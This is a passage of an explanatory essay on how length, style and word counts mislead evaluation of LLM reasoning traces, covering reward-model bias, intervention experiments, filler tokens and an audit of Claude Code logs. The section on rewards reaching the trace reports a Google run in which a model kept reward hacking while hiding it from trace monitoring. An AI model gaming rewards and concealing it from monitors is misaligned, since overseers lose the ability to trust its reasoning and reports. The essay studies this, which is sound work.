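Readers may have good reason to prefer longer answers, which is a fair objection to all these corrections. A worked explanation lets them check the result, and a list can make instructions easier to follow. Singhal and colleagues accept that a longer answer may be more informative. LMSYS concedes that its analysis is observational, and notes that a step-by-step explanation on a reasoning question could make an answer both longer and better. The regression would then count some of that improvement as an effect of length, and a model that explains its work well would fall too far in the ranking.

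A style-controlled rank is therefore best read as an estimate of how a model would do against rivals with equally long and equally formatted answers. This estimate is useful to someone who suspects that a developer tuned for votes. The original ranking may be more relevant to someone choosing a model to use as it is, provided that they share the voters' tastes. LMSYS hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting, which would separate a preference for length from a preference for what the extra words contain.

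The same doubt applies to features that seem unrelated to padding. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (November 2026) had seven students of English and psychology compare 60 pairs of short stories. In each pair, one story came from a reasoning model and the other from a model of the same family without reasoning training. Of the features the researchers counted, sentence length had the strongest link with preference. The shorter the reasoning model's sentences were relative to the other model's, the more readers chose its story (correlation −0.59).

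Nearly all the evidence linking shorter sentences to reader preference comes from one model family. GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's, and the correlation in those 40 pairs was −0.55. In the 20 pairs from DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, it was −0.25 and not significant. Those two models write sentences of almost equal length, so the study had little chance of detecting an effect there. Readers also preferred V3's stories slightly more often, which sentence length can't explain. The pattern may only describe how GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o, so it doesn't establish that short sentences are a general sign of good fiction.

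In the same data, word count had a misleading overall correlation with preference of −0.34, although the correlation within each family was weakly positive. Pooling the families reversed the sign because R1's stories were longer and less popular than V3's, while GPT-5's were shorter and more popular than GPT-4o's.

The study also had an automatic judge score the stories. Its designers had chosen the judge's settings to agree with human ratings of an earlier set of stories, where the correlation was a fairly good 0.644. On the new stories, the judge scored the reasoning model higher in 59 of 60 pairs, while the readers chose it only 55.2% of the time. Stories with shorter sentences got higher scores, especially for engagement, where the correlation was −0.70. But the judge also scored R1 higher in 19 of 20 pairs, so something besides sentence length must also have affected its scores.

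If a developer used this judge as a reward, the language model would probably learn to write shorter sentences, even though the readers agreed on their overall preference barely more often than chance. An automatic judge can turn a slight tendency in people's choices into a nearly fixed rule, much as WebGPT's small preference for length became a correlation of 0.72.

### Rewards that reach the reasoning text

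Most of this evidence concerns finished answers. Developers can avoid the problem in reasoning traces by rewarding only the correctness of the final answer. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way, apart from a reward for format. But some developers also use process reward models, which score the steps of the reasoning. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that these models also have a strong length bias, so the length of a step distorts its score. A reward on the final answer may also affect the trace indirectly, since the same network writes both.

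An accident at Google shows what can happen when a reward acts on the trace. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means taking shortcuts, such as satisfying an automatic test without doing the task it was supposed to check. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details and describes the run as small and not part of any production model.

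During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone monitoring the traces by word count would have missed this and concluded that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts.

If the 26% increase applies to the hacks themselves, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, with silent hacks rising from about 11 to 46 and openly mentioned ones falling from about 89 to 80. Hacking words fell by 61%, far more than the 10% drop in openly mentioned hacks, so the word count was a poor measure even of those. Each mention may have become shorter or used different words.

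Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reward was no longer computed from the traces, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. This makes it much more likely that the penalty caused the drop in the first run, although two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a production model. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

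Models may also differ in how easily their traces can change while their behavior stays the same. Citing figures from Google's report, Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest score of any current model on CoTControl, which tests how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. A model that can easily keep a word out of its trace can do so without changing how it solves the problem.

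The same reasoning applies to hedges and self-corrections. If a grader reads the traces and gives lower scores to those that sound unsure, "maybe" will become rarer whether or not the model has become more reliable. Before treating a fall in hedging as a good or bad sign, one should find out whether anything in training scored the traces. Developers sometimes disclose this in their safety reports or model documentation.

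### Testing a score for a length or style bias

Someone with access to the reward model, or to an automatic judge that stands in for it, can measure the bias directly. A regression on several answers to each prompt is the cheapest way to start:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \alpha_i + \beta \log(\text{length}_{ij}) + \delta\, c_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

As in the earlier regression on trace length, each prompt has its own baseline, here $\alpha_i$, and $c_{ij}$ indicates whether an answer is correct. Without the correctness term, $\beta$ could be positive only because longer answers are more often right. If $\beta$ stays clearly positive with that term included, the score rises with length among equally correct answers. This might still be because longer answers have some other useful quality, such as a clearer explanation.

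The users in the running example can't access the developer's reward model, but they can test their own judgments the same way. They could collect answers from the old and new versions, hide which is which, vote on pairs, and fit LMSYS's regression with two models and one length term. If the old version's advantage disappears once the regression includes length, their votes may reflect a preference for longer answers.

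Singhal and colleagues measured how much of a training gain came from length by comparing answers of similar length from before and after training. They sorted the answers into groups 20 tokens wide, measured the rise in reward within each group, and averaged the results, giving larger groups more weight. In an invented example with two groups, the starting model writes 80 short answers with an average reward of 1.0 and 20 long ones with an average of 3.0. The trained model writes 20 short answers averaging 1.1 and 80 long ones averaging 3.1. The overall average rises by 1.3, from 1.4 to 2.7, but the average within each group rises by only 0.1, so about 92% of the gain comes from writing more long answers.

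In the real data, gains within length groups made up only 2% of the total improvement in reward on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. But on WebGPT and Stack, the two models' answers overlapped at few lengths, so the comparison is unreliable. The researchers trained another set of models with a stronger penalty for drifting, which kept lengths closer together. The shares were then 15%, 19% and 57%, so length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD.

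Matching two answers on length leaves all their other differences in place. Rewriting an answer changes only its style and keeps the content as constant as possible. *One Bias After Another* gives a prompt that asks a model to make a solution at least two to three times longer while keeping the same answer. If the reward model scores the padded version higher than the original, it is rewarding the extra text. A test of hedging would add or remove expressions of doubt and leave every step of the argument unchanged.

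The weak point is the rewriting, because a model asked to expand a solution may add a helpful explanation or introduce a mistake, and either could legitimately change the score. Checking a sample of the rewrites by hand will catch some of these changes. Another safeguard is to have the model shorten the long version to its original length, then score it again. If the twice-rewritten text scores about the same as the original, the rewriting probably changed the content little, and the change in the long version's score is mostly due to its style.

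## Changing the text to see whether the answer changes

Researchers can change a reasoning trace while keeping the model and the problem the same, then check whether the answer changes. This avoids the main weakness of correlations, because the problem's difficulty can't explain a difference between two traces for the same problem. The results depend a good deal on how researchers change the text. Cutting a trace short, asking the model for a short one and filling a trace with dots all change its length, but they affect the answer differently.

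### Turning the effort setting up and down

Many reasoning models have a setting for how much they reason. Vankov and colleagues varied it for gpt-oss-120b on six of the tasks from the study of human thinking time. They compared five conditions, including one with no reasoning trace, and accuracy barely changed on five of the six tasks. They argue that if trace length reflected the work a problem requires, changing the length should have affected accuracy.

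But Hu and Wang found that choosing low, medium or high effort hardly changes trace length on these tasks. They think the setting works as an upper limit, which the model rarely reaches on problems like these. If so, comparing the three settings can't show the effect of length, because length barely varied.

That objection doesn't apply to the condition with no trace. The result there suggests that gpt-oss-120b can do most of these tasks without writing anything down, which is unsurprising for sums of one- and two-digit numbers. We can infer little from it about problems that the model can't solve that way.

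Turning reasoning on can greatly improve accuracy on harder questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) compared GPT-5 with and without reasoning on two sets of factual questions. With reasoning, accuracy rose from 20.1% to 41.4% on SimpleQA and from 14.6% to 64.9% on FRAMES, and the model used an average of only 477 and 675 reasoning tokens, respectively.

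Some of that gain came from answering more often. Without reasoning, GPT-5 got 14.6% of the FRAMES questions right and hallucinated on 10.4%. If both figures are shares of all questions, it left about three quarters of them unanswered, compared with about a fifth when it used reasoning. Answering more often also risks more hallucinations. On SimpleQA, reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.8 points but its hallucination rate by 19.0 points.

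More reasoning can also make answers worse. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) gave two models that read images several token budgets for the same problems:

| Reasoning budget in tokens | Counting colors | Working out volume |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.0% | 37.4% |
| 1,024 | 56.7% | 20.7% |
| 2,048 | 59.2% | 20.3% |
| 4,096 | 58.6% | 19.8% |

The researchers think the results differ because a model can count colors step by step in words, while estimating volume depends on judging a three-dimensional structure, and extra text doesn't reliably correct a bad first estimate. Whatever the reason, someone who tested only one task would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

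The effect of reasoning also depends on the prompt. In *Much Ado about Prompting*, GPT 5.4 performed three tasks that involved classifying text messages from experiments. With a minimal prompt, reasoning changed accuracy by +9.5, −11.5 and +19.7 points. When the prompt included the full coding instructions, reasoning changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points in either direction. Raising reasoning effort from low to extra high brought no significant improvement at any step.

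The users whose traces shrank from 2,000 words to 600 could run this kind of test if the product has an effort setting. They would run their fixed tasks at several settings, confirm that the trace length changes, and grade the answers. If accuracy were the same at 600 and 2,000 words, the shorter traces would be unlikely to be the problem. The comparison is imperfect because the setting can change what a model writes as well as how much.

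Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, separated these effects for two gpt-oss models on multiple-choice questions. They took a finished trace written at low or medium effort, cut the high-effort trace for the same question to the same length, and made the model answer from each. Accuracy was 14.5 to 26.3 points higher with the finished traces than with the cut ones.

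Carlon and colleagues also stopped all the traces at 512 tokens. Lower effort did better mainly because it had already reached a conclusion, not necessarily because each token of its reasoning was better. Between 3.4 and 15.8 points of the gap came from cases where the lower-effort trace had finished and the high-effort one hadn't. Cases where neither had finished contributed between −1.0 and 3.2 points. High effort could still be more accurate when it had time to finish. Lower-effort traces also had more digits and operators and fewer phrases that introduce an alternative strategy, so changing the effort setting could shift several surface statistics at once.

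### Forcing a model past its stopping point

A reasoning model writes a special marker when it finishes its trace. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, blocked that marker, added the word "Wait" and let the model continue. They repeated this many times with three small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, using three sets of mathematics problems. To get shorter traces, they capped the number of tokens.

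In one of these tests, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. Accuracy also rose and then fell for the other combinations of model and problem set.

Ghosal and colleagues explain the pattern by the spread of the model's answers. They treat an answer as a point on a line, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_\pi$ and variance $\sigma_\pi^2$. The reward follows a bell curve with mean $\mu_r$ and variance $\sigma_r^2$. Writing $s$ for $\sigma_\pi^2 + \sigma_r^2$, the expected reward is

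$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi s}}\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_r-\mu_\pi)^2}{2s}\right)$$

This is largest when $s = (\mu_r - \mu_\pi)^2$. If the model's typical answer is wrong, a little more spread helps because some answers land near the right one, but too much spread leaves few of them there. When the researchers sampled several answers after each "Wait", the answers did become more varied.

They conclude that the early gains are an illusion and not better reasoning. The formula can't establish that, because holding $\mu_\pi$ fixed assumes that further thinking never moves the typical answer toward the right one, which is the point in dispute. A rise from 82.2% to 87.3% is also useful whatever causes it. Their practical advice to write several independent traces and take the most common answer is sounder. With the same total number of tokens, this was up to about 20% more accurate than extending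 a single trace.

A model might also do worse here because it never learned to continue after repeated forced interruptions. The decline at 15,980 tokens is good evidence against forcing a model to continue, but weaker evidence that a trace of that length is harmful when the model writes it without being forced.

A milder version of the experiment tests whether "wait" itself does anything. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) forced one of the same small models to continue up to three times, using different words:

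| What the researchers inserted | GSM8K (school mathematics) | AIME 2024 (competition) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.1% | 23.9% |
| "Alternatively" | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| "Hmm" | 79.5% | 24.5% |
| "Wait" | 80.1% | 23.9% |
| A new token trained for the purpose | 83.7% | 24.1% |

Inserting "wait" raised the score by two points on the easier problems but did not raise it on the harder ones. The most effective insertion on GSM8K was a trained token with no meaning in ordinary language, though the training gave it an obvious advantage. The number of times "wait" appears in a trace is therefore a poor guide to how much useful rechecking the trace contains.

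The same researchers found that strict grading can understate a model's ability, since a model may reach the right answer but fail to put it in the required format. They used a second model to grade those cases. Anyone who sees accuracy fall after forcing a model to continue should check for formatting failures before concluding that the reasoning got worse.

### Revealing a trace in stages

In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) studied when a model's answer settles. They cut finished reasoning traces at every tenth of their length, gave each partial trace back to the model, ended the reasoning there, and recorded the probability of each answer letter. They tested five Qwen3 and gpt-oss models on two multiple-choice benchmarks.

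Accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose from between 30.8% and 42.3% with no trace to between 49.0% and 73.1% with the full trace. The steepest gains came in the last 40% of the trace, so the text near the end was often needed to reach the right answer. However, the answers to between 7% and 11% of the GPQA questions changed from right to wrong over the course of the trace, compared with 4% to 5% on the broader benchmark MMLU-Pro.

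In the same data, shorter traces were associated with higher accuracy across questions. Both findings can be true because harder questions tend to produce longer traces, but the model still does better on such a question with the whole trace than with part of it. Someone who knew only the correlation might have truncated the long traces and lost correct answers.

Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell substantially between 90% and 100% of the trace, although nothing had gone wrong with the argument. The drop occurred because the model often wrote a formatting command that puts the final answer in a box, and this biased the next token toward the letter "A".

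Ballon and colleagues then replaced the full trace with other text of the same length:

| Text given to the model | Accuracy compared with no trace |
|---|---|
| Its own trace | +18.1 to +33.1 points |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 points |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 points |
| A trace from another question | −18.4 to +3.0 points |

The shuffled trace matches the original on length, vocabulary variety and hedge count, so these statistics can't explain why the original helps so much more. He et al. found no benefit from a trace with shuffled tokens. The small gain here may come from the answer options, since a shuffled trace can still mention one option more often than the others.

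The trace from another question often made the answers worse, even though it looks like normal reasoning to a reader who judges it by its style.

Even a relevant trace can mislead a model. When one model's partial trace led to a wrong answer, Ballon and colleagues had another model continue from it. On GPQA, the second model recovered 42.9% to 68.1% of the time when it started from the first fifth of the trace, but only 25.5% to 50.3% of the time when it started from the first four fifths. Selection probably explains some of this drop, because a question that the first model still gets wrong so late is likely to be hard. But the second model also repeated the first one's wrong answer more often when it saw more of the trace.

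Cutting a finished trace measures what the removed text contributed to that trace, so these results don't show that the users' 600-word traces are too short. The first 600 words of a 2,000-word trace usually stop in the middle of an argument, while a trace that ends naturally at 600 words has reached a conclusion. A model that has learned to write briefly may not need the extra text.

### Padding a trace with filler

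Filler tokens add length without adding visible reasoning. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reviews the history of testing whether they help models. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced models' reasoning with rows of periods and found no benefit. In 2024, Pfau and colleagues showed that small models can learn to use filler, but only after training designed for the task, using reasoning that splits into parallel parts. Ryan Greenblatt later found that some of the strongest commercial models benefit without such training. Adding 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that require three linked facts.

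Brauer and colleagues found the same effect in open models. They put dots, numbers or letters between a question and the place for the answer, and the models wrote no other reasoning. DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations rose from 31% to 61%. On questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", it rose from 54% to 72%. On questions that required adding two looked-up facts, it rose only from 21% to 24%. Filler placed before the question didn't help, and as the amount of filler grew, the gains leveled off and then reversed.

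The researchers also found that the models' internal states at the filler positions contained intermediate values, such as the two numbers the model had to add. To test whether the answer depended on those states, they copied them from one question into another. In the Mozart-style questions with 100 dots, the model then gave the first question's answer 13% of the time, and that answer became much more likely overall.

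So the network's internal state at a dot's position can carry an intermediate result, even though the dot's text can't. This is consistent with the proof by He and colleagues, which concerns long chains of dependent steps. A system of equations like these needs only a few such steps, and more positions let the network do more computation on the equations before it answers.

The kind of filler can greatly affect accuracy. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a Qwen3 model given ten worked examples and no filler multiplied four-digit numbers correctly 90.6% of the time. Using Fibonacci numbers as filler raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, while names of animals, fruits or colors reduced it to almost zero. A list of different animal names has the highest possible lexical density and type-token ratio, so on this task the text with the richest vocabulary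 was among the most harmful. On a variable-counting task, every kind of filler helped.

*Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports that filler improved scores on general-knowledge and science questions by up to 12.4 points, with smaller models generally gaining more. However, long runs of a special padding token severely hurt performance in every model tested except one. Filler helps only under some conditions, and none of these results suggests that it can replace written reasoning on hard problems.

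Researchers can also use padding to test whether a statistic responds to length alone. *U-Space* describes a test of this kind with Gemma 4 on 24 short factual questions, like what color snow is. The researchers put a counting sequence of up to 20,000 tokens in the reasoning section and kept the answer the same. At every length, they checked that the model would still have given that answer. Since the answer didn't change, a good measure of confidence should have stayed fairly steady.

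Scores that sum uncertainty over all tokens rose as the sequence got longer. Scores that average it moved toward the low uncertainty of counting, because each new number was easy to predict. A score read only at the end of the reasoning changed modestly before leveling off. Totals and averages can therefore move in opposite directions when nothing relevant has changed.

Hedge counts have the same problem. Suppose a 500-word trace has five hedges, a rate of 10 per 1,000 words. If the model adds 4,500 words of routine calculation with no hedges, the rate falls to 1 per 1,000 while the total stays at five. If the routine text contains an occasional "maybe", the total rises and the rate still falls. Reporting both the total and the rate makes it easier to see that the added text, rather than a change in confidence, changed the numbers.

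### Training on traces from the wrong problem

A trace from another question harms a model trained on relevant traces, but a model trained only on irrelevant ones may respond differently. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models from scratch on mazes like those in Palod and colleagues' study of trace length. Some models learned from correct records of an A\* search, each followed by the solution. Others learned from records that had been swapped between mazes, so that each solution followed a search of a different maze.

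The models trained on swapped records solved about as many mazes as those trained on correct ones, and did better on mazes unlike those in training. Both kinds did much better than models trained on solutions alone. Even the models trained on correct records sometimes wrote an invalid search followed by a valid path. Further training with GRPO raised the share of correct paths but didn't make the written searches more valid.

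Valmeekam and colleagues take this as evidence that traces don't need to mean what a reader thinks they mean. That is convincing for these models, but the experiments by Ballon and colleagues suggest that the content of a large model's trace does matter. Training on swapped records doesn't teach a model to rely on what they contain. Qwen3 and gpt-oss learned from text in which the reasoning usually bears on the answer, and they performed worse when their reasoning was replaced with irrelevant reasoning.

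The maze results undermine the common assumption that a well-formed trace followed by a right answer shows that the model reached the answer by those steps. To find out whether it did, one has to change a step and see whether the answer changes accordingly.

### Asking for terse reasoning

Carlon and colleagues tested two instructions that asked Qwen3-14B to be brief. The first asked for concise reasoning and gave a token limit. It shortened typical traces by 12% to 17% and had no consistent effect on accuracy when the researchers stopped traces with and without the instruction at the same point.

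The announced number had almost no effect on length. On GPQA, raising it from 512 to 16,384 tokens changed the median trace from about 3,740 tokens to 3,925. So a stated limit, like the 25-word one in Claude Code, doesn't prove that the text became that short, and anyone investigating its effect needs to measure the length of the output.

The second instruction asked the model to reason concisely and give a usable answer early. On 500 MMLU-Pro questions, it shortened the median trace from 1,083 tokens to 679. When runs were stopped at 512 tokens, it raised accuracy from 59.7% to 63.5%. Much of the gain came from finishing sooner, since the share of runs that had finished with a right answer within that limit rose from 18.2% to 31.9%. But among pairs in which neither run had finished, accuracy was still 2.7 points higher with the instruction, so it had also improved the early reasoning somewhat.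 When runs were stopped at 2,048 tokens, the overall difference was only 1.0 point and could have been due to chance.

A terse trace can thus be as good as a longer one, or better under a tight limit. But these instructions may change which steps a model takes as well as how it words them, so they can't isolate lexical density. A direct test would start from finished traces and change only the wording:

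1. Remove the function words from each trace and leave the equations alone.
2. Give the shortened trace back to the model and force an answer, as Ballon and colleagues did.
3. Do the same with the original trace.
4. Do the same after removing an equal number of randomly chosen words.

Removing function words from the text raises its lexical density by Ure's definition but keeps the same nouns, verbs and numbers. If a model gave the same answers with the shortened text as with the original, the extra density would be harmless for that model. If accuracy fell, but by less than with random deletion, function words would matter less than the average word.

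A careful version of the test would keep "not", "if", "unless" and "before", because they affect a sentence's logic as well as its grammar. Removing "not" from "x is not less than 5", for example, reverses the meaning. Removing these words in a separate run would show whether any harm came from lost logic or just from unfamiliar prose.

The experiments with shuffled traces and animal names show that high lexical density is not enough to make reasoning useful. Shuffling a trace leaves its proportion of content words unchanged but removes most of its benefit, and a list of animal names has maximum density but can ruin the answer. These experiments don't establish how much worse a model performs when its own reasoning becomes denser.

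### Looking past the words

If word counts are such weak evidence of what a trace does, one alternative is to measure the computation inside the network. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called the deep-thinking ratio. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and one can convert the state after any layer into a provisional prediction of the next token. This prediction settles in an early layer for some tokens and keeps changing until near the last layer for others.

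For token $t$ in a network of $L$ layers, let $p_{t,l}$ be the prediction after layer $l$. Chen and colleagues compare it with the final prediction using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ:

$$\text{JSD}(p, q) = H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{1}{2}H(p) - \frac{1}{2}H(q)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The settling layer $c_t$ is the first one at which the divergence is 0.5 or less. The ratio is the share of tokens that settle in roughly the last 15% of layers:

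$$\text{DTR} = \frac{\text{number of tokens with } c_t \ge \lceil 0.85\,L \rceil}{\text{number of tokens}}$$

In a network of 36 layers, a token counts if it settles at layer 31 or later. (The pseudocode in the paper uses 0.15 in place of 0.85, which would move the cutoff to layer 6, so anyone who reimplements the measure should follow the formula.)

Across eight model set-ups and four benchmarks, the ratio's correlation with accuracy averaged 0.683, while token count's averaged −0.594. It is fairer to compare the ratio with shortness, which averaged +0.594, and with an existing measure of the model's confidence, which averaged 0.605. The ratio is still better on average, but by less than the opposite signs suggest. Its correlation was negative in two of the 32 cases, including −0.657 for a Qwen3 model on AIME 2024.

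These correlations also look stronger than they would for single answers. Chen and colleagues sorted the responses into five groups by their ratio and correlated the ratio with each group's average accuracy, so each correlation comes from only five points. The groups can contain different questions, so difficulty may explain part of the relation. Their practical test is more persuasive. Voting among the responses with the highest ratios matched or beat an ordinary majority vote with about half the computation, because the ratio of a short opening was enough to reject weak attempts.

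The ratio also depends on style, so terser writing could look like deeper thinking. Chen and colleagues observe that function words such as "and" and "is" often settle early, while results after an equals sign settle late. Suppose 15 of a trace's 100 tokens settle late. If the model drops 30 early-settling function words and nothing else changes, the ratio rises from 0.15 to 0.21. In the researchers' graph for one gpt-oss model, the ratio ranges only from about 0.135 to 0.18.

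*U-Space* compares words and internal states more directly. It counted the different words of doubt in each trace and tested how well the count predicted errors among traces of similar length. For three models, the AUROC was 0.521, 0.544 and 0.586, little better than guessing. The paper's internal score combines the spread of the model's predictions with how strongly its internal state at the end of the trace points toward words of doubt. On the same test, this score reached 0.684, 0.710 and 0.683. The internal states evidently contain information about errors that the word count misses. Even so, an AUROC of about 0.7 leaves many wrong answers undetected.

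Another approach is to measure how the steps of an argument fit together. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, turn a trace into a graph whose nodes are single claims and whose links are deductions. Their tests use 21 kinds of grid puzzle, for which a program can check every claim. They define reasoning-flow efficiency as

$$\eta = \frac{\log |V| - H_{\text{str}}}{\log |V| - \log |C^*|}$$

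where $|V|$ is the number of claims in the graph, $|C^*|$ is the smallest number of claims that specifies the solution, and $H_{\text{str}}$ measures how widely the flow of deductions spreads. If the flow spreads evenly over every claim, $H_{\text{str}}$ equals $\log |V|$ and the efficiency is 0. If it spreads evenly over a set as small as the minimum, the efficiency is 1.

Take an invented trace with 200 claims for a puzzle that needs 20. If its flow is as spread out as an even flow over 120 claims, then

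$$\eta = \frac{\log 200 - \log 120}{\log 200 - \log 20} \approx 0.22$$

The result is 0.60 when the flow is as concentrated as one spread evenly over 50 claims. In a real example, one model solved the same puzzle correctly twice, with efficiencies of 0.059 and 0.362.

Efficiency had a correlation of −0.05 with token count, so a trace's length gave almost no information about how focused its logic was. Longer traces contained more checking relative to the claims that led to the solution (correlation 0.53). Efficiency had a correlation of only 0.33 with the share of claims that were true. It also rose slightly with the number of times a trace restated each claim (0.27), so it doesn't penalize the repetition a reader would notice first.

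The measure is hard to apply outside grid puzzles. In a grid puzzle, a program can check whether a certain square must be empty, and the solution determines which claims were necessary. A debugging session has no fixed list of necessary claims, so someone would have to decide which statements count as claims and which of them follow from others. Berdoz and colleagues suggest using unit tests for code and symbolic checks for mathematics. Users of a product that shows only summaries of its traces can't get the graph or the deep-thinking ratio, so they would have to compare graded answers instead.

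## Auditing a suspected decline: Claude Code in early 2026

In the summer of 2023, many ChatGPT users believed that its GPT-4 model had become worse, and a study seemed to confirm it. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June versions 50 easy programming problems. The share of answers that ran as written and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the researchers hadn't checked whether the code itself was correct. When Chen and colleagues revised their paper, they removed the added text and retested the code. The June version solved 70% of the problems, and the March version still solved 52%.

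The same study also reported a drop in arithmetic, which is harder to dismiss. It first tested the models only on prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor tried composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "composite", so neither could do the task. But in the revised study, with 500 numbers of each kind, GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. The choice of composites probably accounts for the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with small factors, while Chen and colleagues' random sample included many even numbers and multiples of five, which the March version could rule out as primes with a line of working. The June version ignored the instruction to work step by step, and its much shorter answers were less accurate.

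### The complaint and the logs behind it

A similar dispute broke out over Claude Code in spring 2026. On April 2, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, complained on GitHub that the tool had become unusable for complex engineering. According to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, the complaint drew more than 2,200 reactions within days. It included an audit of the users' own logs, whereas most such complaints rest on impressions and a few screenshots.

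benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, published the full analysis. Claude Code works through tool calls, such as opening a file, editing it or running a command, and it saves a record of every session on the user's computer. The audit covers 6,852 session files from January 30 to April 1, with 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning. Its main conclusion is that Claude had begun to reason less, and therefore edited code before it had read enough of it.

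### Measuring reasoning that nobody could read

Between March 5 and March 12, readable reasoning gradually disappeared from the logs, a change the audit calls redaction. Each reasoning block still had a signature, which Anthropic's developer documentation describes as an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. Encryption hides the words, but a longer text still produces a longer signature. In the 7,146 blocks with both a signature and visible text, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.971.

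benvanik used this relation to estimate the length of the hidden blocks. The figures in the audit imply a simple conversion:

$$\text{estimated characters} = \frac{\text{signature length}}{2.65}$$

A signature of 1,464 characters, for example, gives an estimate of about 553 characters. The median estimate was 2,200 characters from January 30 to February 8, 720 in late February, 560 in the first days of March, and 600 after March 12.

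Estimating reasoning length from signatures is the cleverest part of the audit, because it doesn't depend on what Anthropic chose to display. But Anthropic's documentation describes the visible text as a summary, so 2,200 characters is probably the length of a summary, and the full reasoning was longer. The percentage drop is still meaningful if the summaries shrank in proportion to the reasoning. If every signature contains a fixed amount of extra data, the conversion overestimates the length of short blocks, and the real drop was larger than the estimate.

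A more serious problem is that the audit reports the median length of a reasoning block, not the total reasoning per task. On February 9, Anthropic made adaptive thinking the default for its new model, Claude Opus 4.6. This mode lets the model decide whether and how much to reason. According to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, which also offers Claude, it also automatically lets the model reason between tool calls. Suppose a model used to write one block of 2,200 characters before starting a task and now writes four blocks of 550 as it works. The median block has shrunk by 75%, but the total is the same. Whether this happened depends on how Claude Code worked before the change, which the audit doesn't examine.

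The median can also miss a real decline. If the model skips reasoning on some turns, those turns may add no block to the data, so they don't lower the median. Adding up the signature lengths for each task and counting the turns with no reasoning would have addressed both problems using the same logs.

### Words, actions and results

The audit also tracked the model's vocabulary and how it used its tools:

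| Measure | January 30 – February 12 | March 8 – 23 | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Simplest" per 1,000 tool calls | 2.7 | 4.7 | Surface statistic |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 21.0 | Surface statistic |
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.0 | Model's actions |
| Edits to files it hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 33.7% | Model's actions |
| Whole-file rewrites, as a share of changes | 4.9% | 10.0% | Model's actions |
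| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 5.9 | User's actions |

The word counts are the weakest evidence here. benvanik takes "simplest" as a sign that the model was looking for the least effort, but it could just as well describe a sensible first test. Both counts are also rates per tool call, so they would double if the model wrote twice as much text between calls, even if the words made up the same share of that text. Self-corrections such as "oh wait" might have increased because the model had moved some of its reasoning from the hidden blocks into its visible messages. In the study by Nyandwi and colleagues, a reasoning model was more accurate on the same problem when it corrected itself.

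The audit also counts words in the user's own prompts, where "simplest" became 642% more common. The prompts contained about 319,000 words before March 8 and 204,000 after, so the reported rates imply roughly three uses before that date and 18 after. The user's repeated complaints about the word may also have led the model to use it.

The figures on reading and editing are much better evidence, because a model that changes a file without first opening it is working differently, whatever words it uses. But that doesn't show that the code was worse, since an experienced programmer who already knows a file can safely edit it without reading it again.

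The audit has no graded results to compare, such as tasks Claude completed, tests its code passed or bugs reviewers found. Interruptions are the closest measure it has, since a user usually interrupts on seeing a mistake. But a user who already distrusts the tool will probably interrupt sooner, so growing suspicion could explain part of the sixfold rise.

### A short baseline and a different workload

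The whole audit depends on the comparison with early February, which is a small baseline. The 72 edits to unread files in the good period were 6.2% of all edits, so the total was about 1,160. The same calculation gives about 14,900 for March 8 to 23. Most of the January logs were gone. benvanik writes that Claude had deleted them, and warns other users that the tool erases old logs by default. The surviving sessions may not have been typical.

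The weekly figures show how much the choice of baseline matters:

| Week starting | File reads per edit |
|---|---|
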